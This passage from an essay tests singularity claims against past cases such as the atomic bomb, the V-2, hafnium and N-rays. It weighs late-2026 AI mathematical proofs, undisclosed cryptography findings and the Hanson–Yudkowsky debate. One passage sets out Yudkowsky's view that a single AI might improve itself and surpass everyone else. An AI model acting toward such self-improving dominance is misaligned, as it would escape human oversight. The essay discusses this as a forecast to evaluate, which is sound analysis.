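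Agreement is the easiest test to misuse. At one point about half the papers on N-rays supported them. The film that persuaded Hitler to support the V-2 showed that the rocket could fly, not that it could win the war. American interest in hafnium was based partly on guesses about Russia. The response to fission in April 1939 is much better evidence. On 22 April Joliot-Curie's team published its neutron count in the journal *Nature*. Within a week British officials were trying to secure uranium and German officials had held a conference on it. Physicists in both countries had read the same measurement and could judge it for themselves.

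The table lists the singularity as four separate claims. Its verdicts on the weapons apply to what supporters promised at the time given, and its verdicts on the singularity apply to the position in December 2026.

| Claim | Mechanism | Repetition | Growth | Forecasts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1940 | Yes, with one uncertain quantity | Yes, for fission | Yes | Yes | Beginning |
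| V-2 will decide the war, 1943 | For the rocket, not for victory | No | For the rocket only | Yes, and it failed | Hitler, for a poor reason |
| Hafnium bomb, 2004 | No workable trigger | No | No | Yes, and tests went against it | No |
| *Die Glocke* (the "Nazi Bell") | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI can do AI research | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Growing |
| This research feeds on itself | Yes, with one uncertain quantity | Barely | Early signs | Yes | Divided |
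| Superintelligence results | Incomplete | Not yet possible | In some fields | Only with a clear definition | Divided |
| Human life changes beyond prediction | Vague | Not yet possible | Unclear | Hardly | Divided |

The V-2 shows why the exact claim matters. It did well as a rocket, and its successors carried people into space. But it was also promised to decide the war, and nobody had worked out how hitting cities would make Britain give up.

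The claim that AI can do AI research is the best supported of the four singularity claims. Developers can describe how a model writes and tests code, outsiders can try the public models, and METR's time horizons keep lengthening. On present evidence, AI can do a large and growing part of the work, though METR's tests of judgement suggest that AI cannot yet do all of it.

The claim that AI research can accelerate itself is in a similar position to the claim, in February 1939, that an atomic bomb could be built. Physicists then knew that a chain reaction was possible in principle, but did not know how many neutrons each splitting nucleus would release. The corresponding unknown for AI is how much progress additional research effort produces, and current estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for runaway progress.

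Within about two months of the announcement of fission, groups of physicists in Paris and New York had measured the neutrons released when uranium splits, and anyone with a neutron source and some uranium could repeat the work. AI companies hold most of the data needed to measure returns to research, and outsiders can check little of it. Even complete data would not show whether those returns will last, since they could fall next year if the easy ideas run out. The physicists did not have this problem, because the average number of neutrons released when a uranium atom splits is a constant of nature.

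Superintelligence is harder to test, because no existing machine exceeds people in nearly every field. Supporters can point to fields where AI has surpassed experts, but they cannot yet show that it will also do so in judgement about open-ended problems. The claim that change will be beyond all prediction is the hardest to test, because a failed forecast would neither confirm nor refute it. Failing these tests today does not make either claim false, since a nuclear chain reaction would have failed most of them in 1934.

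### Proofs and secret findings

The mathematical results of late 2026 are the strongest evidence that AI can do original research. In October, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. According to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December by constructing "exotic" spheres, shapes that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if they can be bent and stretched freely, but not if every step has to be smooth.

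A computer checked the Yang–Mills proof and the main result about the spheres. For such a check, someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program checks each step. A reader does not have to trust OpenAI or understand the whole argument, because anyone with the files can run the checker.

The AI results show the opposite of the pattern Langmuir described. They are easy to detect and have become stronger with time. About a year after models excelled at competition problems for school students, they were settling questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

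However, checking a proof does not repeat the work of finding it. Outsiders can confirm that the exotic spheres exist, but without access to an internal model they cannot check how often it fails, how much computing power it uses or how much help people gave it. That human help matters when judging how much the AI did. The committee of outside experts that accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof relies on.

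Andreas Maier reported that OpenAI had proved how many operations a computer needs, in a standard model, to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes about n log n operations for n measurements, and the new result lowers this to about n√(log n). For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method could take less than a quarter as many operations if constant factors were equal. They may not be, and a faster Fourier transform would do little by itself to speed up AI research. But the result does show that AI can improve algorithms that people have studied for sixty years.

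The cryptography findings of December are harder to judge. Sanders reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. That secrecy recalls Grindell Matthews, but here the companies told the US government first, and The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid. Confirmation by experts who can see the evidence is only a partial substitute for a proof that anyone can check, but it is probably better than publishing details that criminals could use.

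Altman said on a podcast released on 6 December that mathematical models would soon find serious flaws in current cryptography. The companies had announced the day before that they had found some. He deserves little credit for the forecast, because as head of OpenAI he presumably already knew about them.

Both kinds of result support the claim that AI can do AI research, though indirectly, since proving theorems is only one of the skills involved. They also give some support to the claim about superintelligence, because they show AI surpassing experts in fields where correct answers are easy to recognise. They provide almost no evidence about whether each AI system speeds up the development of the next, since a model could prove a hundred famous theorems without doing so.

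They also don't show that life is becoming unpredictable, and the cryptography findings are slight evidence against that claim. Cryptographers had spent years preparing new standards because they expected quantum computers to break the old ones. The weaknesses AI found don't affect the new standards, so companies and governments could respond by bringing forward a move they had already planned.

Evidence for one claim raises the chance of the whole sequence less than people may expect. Suppose each of the four claims depends on the one before it, and someone gives a 60% chance that AI can do AI research and a 50% chance to each later claim if the previous one is true. The chance that all four are true is then 7.5%. If the proofs raise the 60% to 95%, the total rises only to about 12%. These figures are invented, and superintelligence might also arrive through slow human research, but enthusiasm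 about the proofs should not simply carry over to the later claims.

Medicine will provide a different kind of evidence, because drugs must be tested in patients and cannot be checked quickly by software, as proofs can. In September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a new trial a lung-disease drug it had created with AI. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks.

### Choosing the comparison

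All these tests come from past cases, and choosing different cases can change the verdict. None of the seven weapons and weapon legends from the V-2 to red mercury decided a war, while all five earlier technologies, from farming to nuclear weapons, changed human life. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for estimating a probability from a short record, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. By this rule, the next wonder weapon has a 1/9 (11%) chance of deciding a war, and the next great technology has a 6/7 (86%) chance of changing human life. Neither figure means much, because people remember these particular weapons and technologies for how they turned out.

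Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this problem in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson recommended the "outside view", which means ignoring the details of a case and asking how similar cases turned out. This often works well. In a 1994 experiment, psychology students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average and took about 56. They would have made a better estimate by asking how long earlier students had needed.

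Hanson compared the singularity with the four jumps in his growth model: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He expected many people and organisations to share in the next jump, because innovations spread, and he doubted that one AI project could overtake the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky replied that one thesis is much like another, but the first brain and the steam engine have little in common. Because the cases were so few and so different, he thought it better to reason about causes. His favourite comparison was human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain gave one species control of the planet. This suggested to him that a single AI might improve itself and surpass everyone else.

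Hanson and Yudkowsky both had a point. Four events spread over hundreds of millions of years are a poor basis for statistics. But reasoning about causes can also mislead, as it misled Szilard about beryllium. The evolution of the human brain is also a single case, and Yudkowsky already expected an intelligence explosion when he chose it. The evidence so far partly supports each of them. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found flaws in cryptography within a short time of each other, which fits Hanson's expectation that no project would get far ahead. Yet the acceleration has appeared first inside AI laboratories rather than across the economy, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described.

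Fisher and Severini give an older example of how much depends on the reading of history. In the early twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal production doubled. He extended the pattern to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Critics of the singularity can point out that this date has passed, as von Foerster's has. But believers can cite Adams's worry about radium. Badash and colleagues mention that he saw its discovery as a sharp upward turn in the energy available to civilisation and worried about its uncontrolled use.

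The Szilard story is a weak comparison for the same reason. People tell it because he turned out to be right, and almost nobody remembers the dozens of inventors who offered governments death rays in the same years.

### Passing early and failing later

A claim can also do well on several tests and still turn out to be false. From 1927 Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, used flashes of polarised light to identify substances dissolved in water, and announced several new elements. Langmuir recounts that colleagues gave Allison twenty or thirty solutions with secret labels, and he identified them all. Wendell Latimer, a chemist at Berkeley, bet a sceptical colleague ten dollars that the method had some merit. He spent three weeks with Allison, built his own apparatus, convinced the colleague and published a discovery of his own. He could never make the method work again, and he did not know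 why.

Allison had passed a blind test, an outsider had repeated his results, and a doubter had paid up on a lost bet. The warning sign was that, above a very low concentration, adding more of a substance did not strengthen the signal, just as ten of Blondlot's bricks gave off no more N-rays than one.

Nuclear energy failed in another way, because the social forecast was wrong even though the science was right. In January 1939 Szilard described fission to Lewis Strauss, a New York banker, and said he feared atomic bombs but did not expect nuclear power to be worth the cost. In the 1950s Strauss, by then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, often said that nuclear electricity would be too cheap to meter. Reactors now supply about 9% of the world's electricity, and customers still pay for the amount they use. Strauss's forecast depended on building costs, regulation and public fear,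 none of which he could have predicted by measuring uranium.
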